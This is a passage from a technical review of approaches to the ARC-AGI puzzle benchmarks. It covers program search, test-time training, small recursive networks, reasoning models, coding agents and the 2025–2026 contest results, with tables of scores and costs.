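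The last column comes from test-time training. SOAR searched the evaluation tasks, relabelled the programs and trained on them, judging the programs only by the example pairs. Two rounds added 3 to 5 points. Voting over the programs from all five models, 30,000 per task, then solved 52% of the tasks. At least one program gave the right output for 57.25% of them, so always choosing correctly among the candidates would have added about five points.

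Greenblatt's method had scored 42% on the public evaluation tasks with GPT-4o, and SOAR reached about the same score with a single 14B model. But SOAR's 52% is a public score, and systems tested on both the public and hidden tasks of version 1 have usually scored lower on the hidden ones.

Search used nearly all of the computing power, and training only about 5%. To check whether more search alone would have worked better, Pourcel and colleagues gave the untrained 7B model 12,600 attempts per training task, which takes as much computing power as one search, the training and a second search combined. The trained model still scored far higher, although this comparison again used tasks it had trained on.

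### Storing programs in a library

Eric Pang's 2025 system, described in *arc_agi*, the write-up published with the code, keeps programs from earlier tasks in a library and does not change the model's weights. The library starts empty. For each new task, the system runs every stored program on the example inputs and scores it by the number of examples it gets right and the share of correct cells. It draws two programs at random, favoring those with higher scores, and puts them in the prompt along with their errors. The language model, Grok-4, then writes new programs, and the system adds the best one to the library.

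One pass through the 1,000 training tasks of ARC-AGI-2 filled the library with 538 programs. On the semi-private tasks, the system made two passes and asked for five programs per task in each, for ten calls per task. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Pang estimates the cost at $2.56 per task on ARC-AGI-1, less than a third of what Berman's English rules cost with the same model.

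Grok-4 alone scored 66.7% and 16.0%, so the system added about ten points on each version. It's hard to tell how much of this gain came from reusing programs, because the system also had ten attempts per task and received feedback on its errors, and Pang reports no run with an empty library. In the second pass, the best stored program for a task will often be the one the system wrote for that task in the first pass. In that case the library works as a refinement loop and transfers nothing between tasks.

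Pang's library stores whole programs, which can be awkward to reuse. If a version 2 task had cells fall towards whichever edge has a grey marker, the stored falling program would fail on most of the task's examples, although half of its code would be useful. *ArcMemo* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) stores smaller ideas with parameters. The falling program might become the entry "pack the coloured cells against an edge", with the edge as a parameter. A parameter can also be a function. The entry for sorting objects, for example, takes a function that determines what to sort by.

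To write a memory entry, a language model first turns a solution into pseudocode, because entries written directly from code tended to include minor implementation details. It then adds new ideas to the memory or revises existing ones. For a new puzzle, a reasoning model goes through the memory and selects relevant ideas for the prompt, using notes on when each one applies.

Ho and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o4-mini on 100 public evaluation tasks from version 1. The memory started with human-written solutions to 160 training puzzles.

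| Setup | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No memory | 55.17 |
| ArcMemo, all entries in the prompt | 55.17 |
| ArcMemo, selected entries in the prompt | 59.33 |
| The same, with one retry | 67.33 |
| The same, with two retries | 70.83 |

The memory helped only when the system selected entries from it. Even then it added about four points, while the score without memory had a standard deviation of about three points between runs. Retries after feedback from the examples raised the score much more. Ho and colleagues found that the memory mattered less as the number of attempts grew, presumably because the model could rediscover the same ideas without it.

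They also let a simpler, free-text version of the memory grow during the test, adding ideas from newly solved puzzles after every ten tasks. At first, the growing memory scored about the same as a fixed one (56.00 against 56.67). After two retries it scored higher (70.00 against 67.67), but the gap was about the size of the variation between runs.

*HINT* presents a third design, which retrieves similar solved tasks from a library, reasons about them in words and then writes a program. It scored 20.8% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.28 per task, against 5% for the same model writing programs directly. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the library from that of the extra reasoning.

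### Three months on ARC-AGI-2

*Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, describes how Lewis Hemens and a colleague spent three months in 2025 trying to extend SOAR to version 2. They spent thousands of dollars having GPT-5, Gemini and other models write training programs, and planned to train a small Qwen 3 model on these programs before the contest. During the contest's 12 hours, the model would write 128 to 512 programs per task, train on the results, write more programs and choose answers by vote.

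Their best score on the semi-private set was 1.67%, or two tasks out of 120. It came from SOAR's own 14B model, compressed to run faster, with 64 fresh programs and 32 repairs per task.

The most basic of the several reasons Trelis gives is a shortage of correct programs to learn from. Sampling from strong models had produced fully correct programs for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation tasks and 50 of the 137 hardest training tasks.

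The contest's computing limits were another problem. Hemens and his colleague compared repairs with the same number of fresh samples, and on version 2 repairs never did better. Repairs did do better in SOAR, which began them after 3,000 samples. Because accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the sample count, repairs become the better choice only when additional fresh samples add little. Trelis estimates that this takes hundreds or thousands of samples per task, more than the contest hardware could generate.

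Test-time training had the same limits. A network that predicts grids directly can train on a new task's example pairs immediately, but a model that writes programs needs programs to train on, so the system has to search first. That search took over 90% of the running time. Trelis also argues that SOAR's curves make this kind of training look better than it is. The apparent improvement in Mistral Large 2 at 32 samples per task, from 26% to about 41%, used training data from another 6,000 attempts at the same tasks.

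Suppose a model solves one task with probability 1/1,000 per sample and another with probability 1/1,000,000. With 3,000 samples, it finds a correct program for the easier task 95% of the time. Training on that program may make the model produce it often, but the system already has the program and could submit its answer. For the harder task, the model finds a correct program only 0.3% of the time, so there is usually nothing correct to train on. Test-time training raises the score only if the model learns something from its failures, or from other tasks, that makes a correct program for the harder task more likely.

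The researchers also suspected that some version 2 rules are too hard to express in Python. Hemens tried to write one solution by hand and found writing the program much harder than solving the puzzle. But Imbue's later success with Python programs counts against this explanation.

### How much near misses can teach

Relabelling is attractive because it needs no correct programs. Barbadillo tested it first on a drawing problem. He trained a model to write programs that draw up to five points, lines or rectangles, then gave it a picture with 25 coloured squares, which it could not reproduce however many programs it wrote. The model then repeatedly wrote programs, relabelled them and trained on them until it drew the picture perfectly. The method later handled pictures with over 100 elements, and it worked even when Barbadillo did not sort the failed attempts by accuracy.

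Barbadillo found evidence that search with this kind of training beats search alone on ARC when both sample the same number of programs per task. However, the system solved none of the private version 2 tasks.

Drawing is an unusually favourable case because the squares are independent, so a program that places three of them correctly already contains part of the solution. On ARC tasks, a nearly correct output may come from a program that contains none of the rule. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that in the public evaluation set of version 2, the output has the same shape as the input in about 70% of pairs, and in the median pair of this kind only 12.3% of the cells change. A program that returns its input therefore gets about 88% of the cells right on that median pair, and relabelling it produces a puzzle whose rule is to copy the input.

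SOAR's experiments suggest that most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from correct programs, even on version 1. Pourcel and colleagues fine-tuned the 14B model on different selections of programs and measured how many training tasks it solved with 3,000 samples.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29.3% |
| Correct programs only | 34.7% |
| Relabelled programs, chosen at random | 32.4% |
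| Relabelled programs, most accurate only | 34.3% |
| Relabelled programs, half most and half least accurate | 36.5% |

Training on correct programs alone gave about three quarters of the largest gain. Adding relabelled failures in the best proportion raised the score by another 1.8 points, or about seven tasks. Training only on successful repairs, which all end in a correct program, did better than any of these selections and raised the score for fresh samples to 39.2%. Near misses were useful in that training as inputs paired with their corrections.

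Hemens and his colleague found no clear benefit from relabelling on version 2. They compared three mixtures of correct, partly correct and wrong programs, but the results were too noisy to rank them. The mixtures also differed in the number of programs per task. Few of the wrong programs they read looked like the rule of a plausible ARC puzzle. Between 5% and 20% of the programs contained the expected output grids, and relabelling would have taught the model to copy them.

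Invented puzzles have a similar problem even when their rules are more sensible. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* generated 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules and checked that the rules behaved differently. Training on these tasks did not improve a model that predicts grids directly, while further training on 1,920 real tasks raised its mean semi-private score on version 2 from 28.96 to 31.72.

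The same team fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,036 of its own chains of thought that had ended in the correct grid. Under the contest's limits, its score rose from 26.81 to 44.03, but the team attributes most of the gain to better use of the 12 hours allowed. Without a time limit, ARC Prize had measured 42.4 for the model before fine-tuning, so the training and better use of time mainly recovered the points lost to the limit.

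These experiments suggest that near misses carry a weak signal on version 2, at least for small models with small budgets. The bigger obstacle was the lack of correct programs for hard tasks, and Trelis proposed writing them by hand or waiting for stronger models. Such models now exist, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% on version 2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. A small model could learn from their solutions, but Trelis considers that unsatisfying because the aim was for a weak model to progress from easy programs to hard ones without a stronger teacher.

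## Solving the puzzles without writing a program

The NVARC team solved 24.03% of the private tasks by predicting the output grids directly, and won the contest in which Hemens and his colleague's program-writing model solved two of 120 tasks. The winners of the 2024 contest also predicted grids. A system that can do this well without programs may not need to search for them.

### One network design, two kinds of answer

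Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2024 paper that won ARC Prize's top paper award that year. They trained one copy of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model to write a Python function that solves the task (induction) and another copy to write the test output itself (transduction).

Both copies trained on the same invented puzzles. Li and colleagues wrote 100 "seed" programs by hand, each with an English description of a rule, a function that applies it, and a second function that generates suitable input grids. Language models then combined and altered the descriptions and wrote code for the new ones, which produced 100,000 puzzles. Each puzzle came with its rule as code and its test output as a grid, so the copies differed only in what they learned to predict. The first minimised −log P(f | examples, test input), where f is the function that applies the rule,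 and the second minimised −log P(y | examples, test input), where y is the output grid.

On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the program writer solved 18.78% with 2,048 samples per task, and the grid predictor solved 15.25%. Li and colleagues then combined them into a system that used a program if any reproduced the examples and otherwise used the predicted grid. It solved 26.5%. Because the combined system can solve only tasks that the program writer or the grid predictor solves, the program writer must have solved at least about 45 tasks that the grid predictor missed, and the grid predictor at least about 31 that the program writer missed.

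Any two neural networks solve somewhat different tasks, even if they differ only in their random starting weights. Li and colleagues therefore trained many copies of both the program writer and the grid predictor. The sets of tasks solved by networks of the same kind were strongly correlated, but those solved by networks of different kinds were not.

Program writers did better on exact operations such as counting, and on tasks that combine several ideas. Grid predictors did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. A rule like "recolour the lopsided shape" is easy to see but awkward to define in Python. The program writer also depended more on the quality of its training data. When the cheaper GPT-4o-mini wrote the puzzle descriptions instead of GPT-4, the program writer's score fell from 18.78% to 11.07%, while the grid predictor's fell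 from 15.25% to 13.5%.

Li and colleagues then trained on 400,000 puzzles and used much more computing power on each test task.

| Method | Public evaluation tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Programs, 20,000 samples and a majority vote | 38.0% |
| Grid prediction alone | 29.1% |
| Grid prediction with re-ranking | 35.3% |
| Grid prediction with test-time training | 39.3% |
| Grid prediction with both | 43.0% |
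| Programs first, then the best grid predictor | 56.8% |

Re-ranking means scoring the candidate grids again on rotated or recoloured versions of the task. The full combination came close to the average person's score of 60.2%. Another team later improved the test-time training and reached 61.9% with Li and colleagues' models and 47.1% without them. Li and colleagues conclude that test-time training doesn't fully replace program synthesis.

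In 2024, the contest's computing limits hurt the program writer most. With a few hundred samples instead of 20,000, it solved 14% of the public tasks and 4% of the private ones. Its public score fell about four points with each halving of the sample count, similar to the three points Greenblatt gained per doubling. A grid predictor without test-time training still solved 32.25% of the public tasks and 18% of the private ones, and adding the programs raised the private score only to 19%.

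The comparison may slightly favour programs, because every training puzzle had a rule that a language model could write in Python. Li and colleagues also point out that, with unlimited training data, the two kinds of network should in theory behave alike, since either could learn to approximate any function. The difference they found therefore reflects what networks learn from limited data, and larger or better-trained models could narrow it.

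### Training on the examples of one task

Test-time training starts with a network that has already practised on many puzzles and adjusts its weights to fit a new one. On the falling-cells task it would go roughly like this:

1. Hide the output of one example and treat it as a question, with the other two pairs as its examples. The three pairs yield three practice tasks with known answers.
2. Make more practice tasks by rotating and reflecting all the grids of a task together, and by swapping colours. The eight possible orientations turn three practice tasks into 24, and the nine colours can be permuted in 362,880 ways. In some orientations the cells fall sideways or upwards, but each practice task is still consistent because all its grids turn together.
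3. Train the network on the practice tasks. Many systems train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed.
4. Predict the real test output in many orientations and colourings, reverse the change on each prediction, and submit the grids that come up most often.
5. Discard the adjusted weights and begin the next task with the original network.

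Test-time training relies on the information in the example pairs, much as program search does. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-1 by replacing the example outputs with wrong ones of the same structure. The gain from test-time training vanished, and the network solved 2% of the tasks. So with the correct examples, the network was learning something about the rule, not just the format of the grids.

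The gains can be large for a small network. *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a network of 50 million parameters solved 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks when it answered once without adjustment. With test-time training and voting across 128 transformed versions of each task, it solved 47.75%, and pooling three separately adjusted copies raised this to 51.5%. These figures combine the effects of training and voting. Li and colleagues measured the effects separately for their network and found that training alone added 10 points, re-ranking alone added 6, and both together added 14.

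The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1, replaced the vote with a depth-first search for likely answers, which *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes. After training on a task's examples, their language model writes a grid one cell at a time and gives each possible value a probability. The search follows every continuation until the joint probability of the cells so far drops below a cut-off. The probabilities of all complete grids add up to at most 1, so a cut-off of 10% would leave at most ten of them. The search finds every grid above the cut-off, whereas random sampling might draw the most likely grid repeatedly and never reach the fifth most likely.

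The ARChitects then ranked the surviving grids by their probability under several orientations of the task. They called this a product of experts, because it multiplies the probabilities from the different views. Suppose that on the falling-cells task the model gives these probabilities to the stacked answer and to the one with the 5 deleted:

| Answer | Upright | Mirrored | Turned left | Turned right | Average | Product |
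| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacked | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.026 |
| 5 deleted | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.008 |

The average is slightly higher for deleting the 5. The product is more than three times as high for stacking, because a single view in which an answer looks very unlikely greatly lowers that answer's product. This consistency test partly makes up for the lack of a rule to run on the examples.

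Their 2025 system came second, with 16.53% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. It used a masked-diffusion model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which has to fill in the top left corner first and can't change it later, a masked-diffusion model can fill in the cells in any order and revise the whole grid several times.

NVARC's winning entry came from Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA. They followed the ARChitects' 2024 design with a 4-billion-parameter model and put much of their effort into training data. They trained the model on 3.26 million augmented samples, largely from synthetic puzzles, then trained a new adapter for each test task. The entry also included parts based on the small recursive networks described below. NVIDIA's announcement calls the 24.03% a public-leaderboard score, but Chollet and colleagues list it as the private score.

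Later work on the same model has made only moderate progress. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports a mean semi-private score of 33.06% over five runs, with a best of 34.86%, after further training on real tasks and better use of the contest's four graphics processors. Scores from identical runs differ by about two points, so the best score was probably partly luck.

### Small networks trained from scratch

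NVARC's model learned from a large amount of text before training on puzzles, but some much smaller networks start with random weights and learn only from ARC-style grids.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) won the top ARC Prize paper award in 2025. The network has 7 million parameters and keeps two things in memory while it works on a question x. One is its current answer y, and the other is a scratchpad z, a set of numbers that no one reads as an answer. The model repeats this cycle up to 16 times:

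1. Update z several times, each time from x, y and the current z.
2. Update y from the current y and z.

Each pass can therefore correct mistakes in the previous answer. Training checks the answer after every cycle, so the network learns to improve a poor grid as well as produce a good one. The final prediction uses the same procedure as test-time training, which *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) calls standard for these networks. The network answers many transformed versions of the task, and after the transformations are reversed, a vote among the resulting grids decides which two to submit. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

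Researchers disagree about whether recursion explains those scores. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by mvakde, describes an ordinary small transformer without recursion that matched TRM on version 1 after an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card. It scored 7% on version 2. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) retrained TRM and similar networks and found that a plain network without recursion was already competitive on version 1, though recursion helped a lot on sudoku and mazes. No system in that comparison scored above 11.67% on version 2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a simplified TRM did slightly better than the original, scoring 50.0% on version 1 and 8.3% on version 2.

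mvakde also objects to describing TRM as a 7-million-parameter model, because it trains more than 100 million further weights in its embeddings, which are learned vectors that identify individual tasks. Both TRM and mvakde's transformer train on the example pairs of all the test tasks at once, without the hidden test outputs. Gradient descent has to store what is particular to each rule somewhere, and the task's own vector is the obvious place. When mvakde removed the per-task vectors, the score fell from 44% to 24%. Training on each task separately lowered it to 20%, so more than half of the score came from learning across tasks.

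This way of training suits a test where all the tasks are available in advance, but it takes too long for the contest. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) estimates that TRM's training takes about 750,000 steps, while there is time for about 15,000 on the contest hardware, with half as many samples per step. It proposes training the network on public tasks beforehand and then adapting it briefly during the contest. This approach scored about 10% on the public set of ARC-AGI-2 and 6.67% on the semi-private one.

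CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is the purest case because it learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It has 76,000 parameters, starts each puzzle with random weights, and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

Like AlexNot, it looks for the shortest description of a puzzle, but it describes the puzzle with a neural network instead of a program. In outline, its loss, the quantity that training reduces, has three terms:

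KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + Σ −log₂ P(cell | z, θ) + R(θ)

Here z is a set of random numbers that carries information about the puzzle, and θ is the network's weights. The first term measures how far the distribution of z has moved from pure noise, which is the number of bits needed to specify z. The second adds up the bits needed to correct the network's predictions for the known cells. The third penalises complicated weights.

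With an untrained network that gives each of the ten values an equal chance, encoding the 27 example output cells of the falling-cells task takes about 90 bits, the same as writing them out in full. With a network that gives the correct value a 99% chance, it takes 0.0145 bits per cell, or 0.4 in total. So learning the rule shortens the description if the information in z and the penalty on the weights total less than about 89 bits. The network also produces a grid for the test input, for which it has no target. The hope is that the shortest description of the known outputs also produces the correct test output.

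Every term changes smoothly with the weights and with the distribution of z, so gradient descent can lower the total without listing and discarding candidates. The procedure still follows the same principle as choosing the shortest program that fits.

In December 2026, Faisal reported that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, slightly above the best run of the improved NVARC model, which is about 50 times as large. Both scores come from semi-private tasks, so they are roughly comparable, whereas TRM's 8% comes from public tasks. Faisal doesn't say how the model was built or what data it was trained on. If the result holds up, a system can solve about a third of ARC-AGI-2 without text pretraining, but the training puzzles may have supplied much of the knowledge that pretraining would otherwise provide.

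*BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that another small model, with 150 million parameters, answers directly and scores 29.5% on the public evaluation tasks of version 1 for $0.0007 per task, excluding the cost of training. mvakde's 67 cents covers both training and inference, and comes to about $0.0017 for each of the 400 tasks.

### Reasoning models that write out the grid

The highest scores without programs come from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought and then the output grid. In ARC Prize's basic tests, they do this without running any code. OpenAI's o3 was the first to do very well. ARC Prize tested it in December 2024 on the 100 semi-private tasks of version 1, drawing either 6 or 1,024 samples per task.

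| Samples per task | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

Both o3 runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computing power went into more answers per question rather than longer chains of thought. Going from 6 to 1,024 samples is 7.4 doublings, which added 11.8 points, or 1.6 per doubling. This is about half the slope of Greenblatt's curve, although o3 started from a much higher score and had fewer tasks left to solve. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per task to solve the puzzles.

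OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training. The tested version also differed from the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025.

ARC-AGI-2 lowered the scores again, but not for long. The table gives some verified results on its semi-private tasks.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
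| Qwen3.8-27B, extra-high effort | 42.4% | $0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |

The first figure comes from ARC Prize at the end of 2025, and the third from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from 2026, did better than Claude Opus 4.5 at about a fifth of the cost. In early 2026, an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, up from 45% for the version a few months earlier. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, which leaves little room for any method to improve.

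Costs are still high on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, where a model chooses actions instead of writing grids. *Tycho* (2026) lists the verified scores under ARC Prize's standard harness, a minimal interface shared by all models. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.51%, in a run that cost $8,900. By 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 81.2%, in a run that cost $21,900, or about $400 for each of the 55 semi-private games.

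### Where the search went

The reasoning models' scores show that a system does not have to search over explicit programs to solve these puzzles. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that it has to search for something.

The clearest test would use a network that answers in one pass without adapting to the task. On version 1, Li and colleagues' grid predictor solved 29% this way, and the small transformer with 50 million parameters solved 9%. On version 2, mvakde writes that base models, which have had no training in reasoning, still score in single digits. Every high score on version 2 comes from a system that uses a lot of computing power on each task or trains on the test tasks' examples.

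Test-time training and the small networks put that effort into adjusting the weights. Chollet and colleagues count both as refinement loops, in which the weights are the program and the examples supply the feedback. That description is reasonable, but it makes the claim that search is necessary much harder to test, because almost any training would then count as search. These networks do weaken the argument that the search has to be discrete, because TRM, CompressARC and mvakde's transformer adjust continuous numbers and never compare one symbolic rule with another. The ARChitects' system is a mixed case, since it adjusts weights and then searches through discrete output grids.

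Any search in a reasoning model would take place in its chain of thought, and Chollet interpreted o3 as searching over programs written in English. The chain of thought often reads like a search. In an excerpt that ARC Prize published, Claude Opus 4.5 concludes that its answer breaks a constraint and continues, "I need to re-examine the box configuration and explore alternative arrangements". More reasoning effort also raises scores, from 22.8% at Qwen3.8-27B's low setting to 42.4% at extra-high, though longer chains could also help by making the copying and counting more careful.

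An example from ARC Prize shows that the length of a reasoning chain is a poor measure of search. On one version 1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Ninety-six tokens are too few to write out many alternatives, so the shorter chain looks more like recognition than search. The puzzle is public, and Gemini 3 Pro may have seen it in training.

Adding an explicit search to a reasoning model can still improve its results. *Modality-Driven Search* sampled many answers from GPT-5.2 and judged the reasoning behind them. It scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task, 18.7 points above GPT-5.2 Pro at about 2.5 times the cost. Most of its requests failed for technical reasons. In the public run, only 2,216 of 14,106 succeeded, or about 18 per task, and the researchers think retries inflated the semi-private cost.

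Methods can be compared on the contest hardware under the same limits of four graphics processors and twelve hours. These limits allow Qwen3.8-27B about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. The scores below are all on semi-private tasks.

| System | Score |
| --- | --- |
| NVARC's grid model, further trained, with test-time training | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning, with a program as a second answer | 44.03% |
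| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reasoning, with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, agents that write and test programs | 87.22% |

The first three come from *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* and the last from Frieder. The second system writes its grid first and then a Python program, which it checks on the examples. The team found that a program that passes this check gives a second answer that is usually right, while answers cut off at the token limit are rarely right.

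The ranking favours programs, but the first three rows use different models, and a stronger model would raise the score with or without a program. The last two rows start from the same model and still differ by 30 points. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices in design, training and hardware use, so the gap can't be attributed to program writing alone.

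## Coding agents that write, run and repair their own programs

In the program-writing systems described so far, a script ran most of the search. Greenblatt's script determined how many programs to draw, which 12 near misses to send back and when to stop, while GPT-4o answered one prompt at a time. A coding agent leaves most of these decisions to the language model. The model works in a loop, and in each round it can write a file, run a program, read an error message or declare the task finished. The harness carries out each command and returns the output.

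Take the mirror task from earlier, where every example has a full-height red line and the test inputs have lines of other colours. An agent might go about it like this:

1. Print all the grids, including the test inputs.
2. Write a program that copies cells across the column of 2s, and run it on the examples. Every output matches.
3. Run the same program on the test inputs. It returns test A unchanged, which looks wrong.
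4. Rewrite the program to find a line of any colour and height, and run it on everything again.
5. Save a note that the line's colour and height vary.

A script that accepts the first program to fit the examples would have submitted after step 2. Imbue's loop guards against this by using a separate model call to judge how well each program will transfer, but an agent can look at the output and keep working.

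Notes like the one in step 5 matter more on long tasks. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of an agent's commands and results can outgrow it. The agent can still reopen anything it has saved in a file. The Decoder noted that by the time ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, this kind of scaffolding had already spread to commercial coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

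### Changing the harness and keeping the model

Moghe and Chin's low-cost experiments from July 2026 changed only the harness, the software around the model, and kept the model, the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and the scoring the same. They therefore show how much the harness can matter.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt | 15.50% | |
| One prompt that asks for structured step-by-step reasoning | 30.00% | |
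| Five explorers and a definer that writes the program | 57.50% | $0.25 |
| The same, and the definer can send out new explorers | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The last harness is partly an agent. A script still launches the first five explorers, but when a program fails, the model decides, without a fixed threshold, whether to repair it, send out two more explorers or submit what it has. Moghe and Chin found that the model had sent out new explorers in about 75% of this harness's unique solves.

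In the third harness, the number of explorers affected accuracy more than any other setting. Removing the definer's scratchpad, which only gives the model a place to write down its thoughts between steps, lowered accuracy by 5.75 points. The scratchpad probably substituted for the reasoning mode that the researchers had turned off, so a reasoning model might gain less from it.

All four scores come from public tasks and may be somewhat too high. The differences between the rows are more trustworthy because every harness used the same model. A second open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, showed the same pattern of gains on 99 of the tasks.

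### Running a 176-billion-parameter agent offline

Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, leaves more of the work to agents. For each task, several independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, so one agent's misreading can't spread to the others through shared files. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. Unlike a vote, a refiner can read a minority program and find that it handles the test input better. All the agents use one model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, inside Codex, which normally runs OpenAI's own models.

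The contest's four graphics processors are L4s with 24 GB of memory each, or 96 GB in total. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 176 billion parameters, which take up 352 GB at the usual 16 bits each. At three bits each they would take 66 GB, leaving about 30 GB for the agents' working data.

The model consists largely of many sub-networks, or experts, only a few of which run for each token. To fit the model into this space, Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original so that it would lose less accuracy.

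Speed was the other problem. An agent's conversation grows with every command it runs, and if the server discards its internal record of the conversation while a command runs, it has to reprocess the whole text afterwards. Frieder modified SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, to keep part of this record in the computer's main memory and preserve it between commands.

Frieder also trained a small network on the agents' past work to guess the next few tokens. The large model can check several guesses at once, which is faster than writing the tokens one by one.

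The server recorded every token the agents wrote, along with the probability the model had given it. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its past behaviour, can use these probabilities to correct for the difference between the model that acted and the model in training. For each contest track, one of the submissions Frieder selected used weights trained this way.

It is hard to tell how much each of these parts contributed to the 30-point lead over the tool-using agent in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. That agent's score varied only from 52.50% to 56.67% across settings, a difference of five tasks in 120. The agent could also test its programs, so access to an interpreter can't explain the lead. Some of the gap may come from speed, since a faster server gives each agent more time to work within the twelve-hour limit.

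### The ARC Prize 2026 results

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private set, or about 110 of the 120 tasks. NVARC scored 24.03% the year before, or about 29 tasks. Four teams passed 85% and shared a $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

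Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, ahead of Fields Model in second place. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

All the winning systems are open source and run offline. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could include both agents that write programs and networks that adjust their weights, so it is unclear from this description which of these Chen's score depended on. Tufa Labs' approach is a little clearer, at least at an earlier stage. The Duck, its winning entry for ARC Prize's first ARC-AGI-3 milestone in June, used a small open model that played the games by writing and running code.

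The contest also grew. Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025. In 2026, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across the two tracks. With so many entries, the public leaderboard is less reliable, because teams see their scores on it and can keep whichever version does best. Frieder's 87.22% is the highest of a series of public scores, whereas the organisers withheld Chen's private score until the contest had closed.

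Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, but the winning score for the track was 72.56%. If the system was in the final ranking, it must have scored at least three points lower on the private games.

### Games with no instructions

At each step of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player gets a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, along with a set of legal actions. The player isn't told which cells form an object, what the actions do or what the goal is. The only sign of progress is reaching the next level. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* adds that players have to recover from wrong assumptions and carry what they learn from one level to the next.

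The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline set by people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% requires finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

Only actions in the real game count, and a player can think for as long as it likes. An agent that can work out the rules and simulate the game therefore has a large advantage.

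Here is an invented game, much smaller than a real one. The letters are for the reader, since a player would see only colours.

```
# # # # # # #        P  player      K  yellow cell
# P . . # G #        D  red cell    G  green cell
# . # . D . #        #  wall        .  floor
# K . . # . #
# # # # # # #
```

Suppose the agent has learned to move the player and is trying to reach the green cell. It moves right twice, down once, then right into the red cell, and nothing happens. The red cell could be a door or a wall of a different colour. Both rules fit everything the agent has seen so far, just as the stacking and deleting functions both fit the falling-cells examples. A solver can't ask for a fourth example in ARC-AGI-2, but this agent can run an experiment. It steps on the yellow cell, which vanishes, and walks back to the red one, which now lets the player through. The experiment takes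 extra actions, and the agent finishes the level in 13 moves, whereas an agent that knew the rules would need 8.

### Writing a game's rules as a program

A coding agent can write down what it has learned as a world model, a program that predicts what each action will do:

```python
MOVES = {"up": (-1, 0), "down": (1, 0), "left": (0, -1), "right": (0, 1)}

def step(state, action):
    row, col, has_key = state
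    r, c = row + MOVES[action][0], col + MOVES[action][1]
    if (r, c) in WALLS or ((r, c) == DOOR and not has_key):
        return state                                  # nothing moves
    return (r, c, has_key or (r, c) == KEY)

def first_error(history):
    for before, action, after in history:
        if step(before, action) != after:
            return before, action, after              # what the model got wrong
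```

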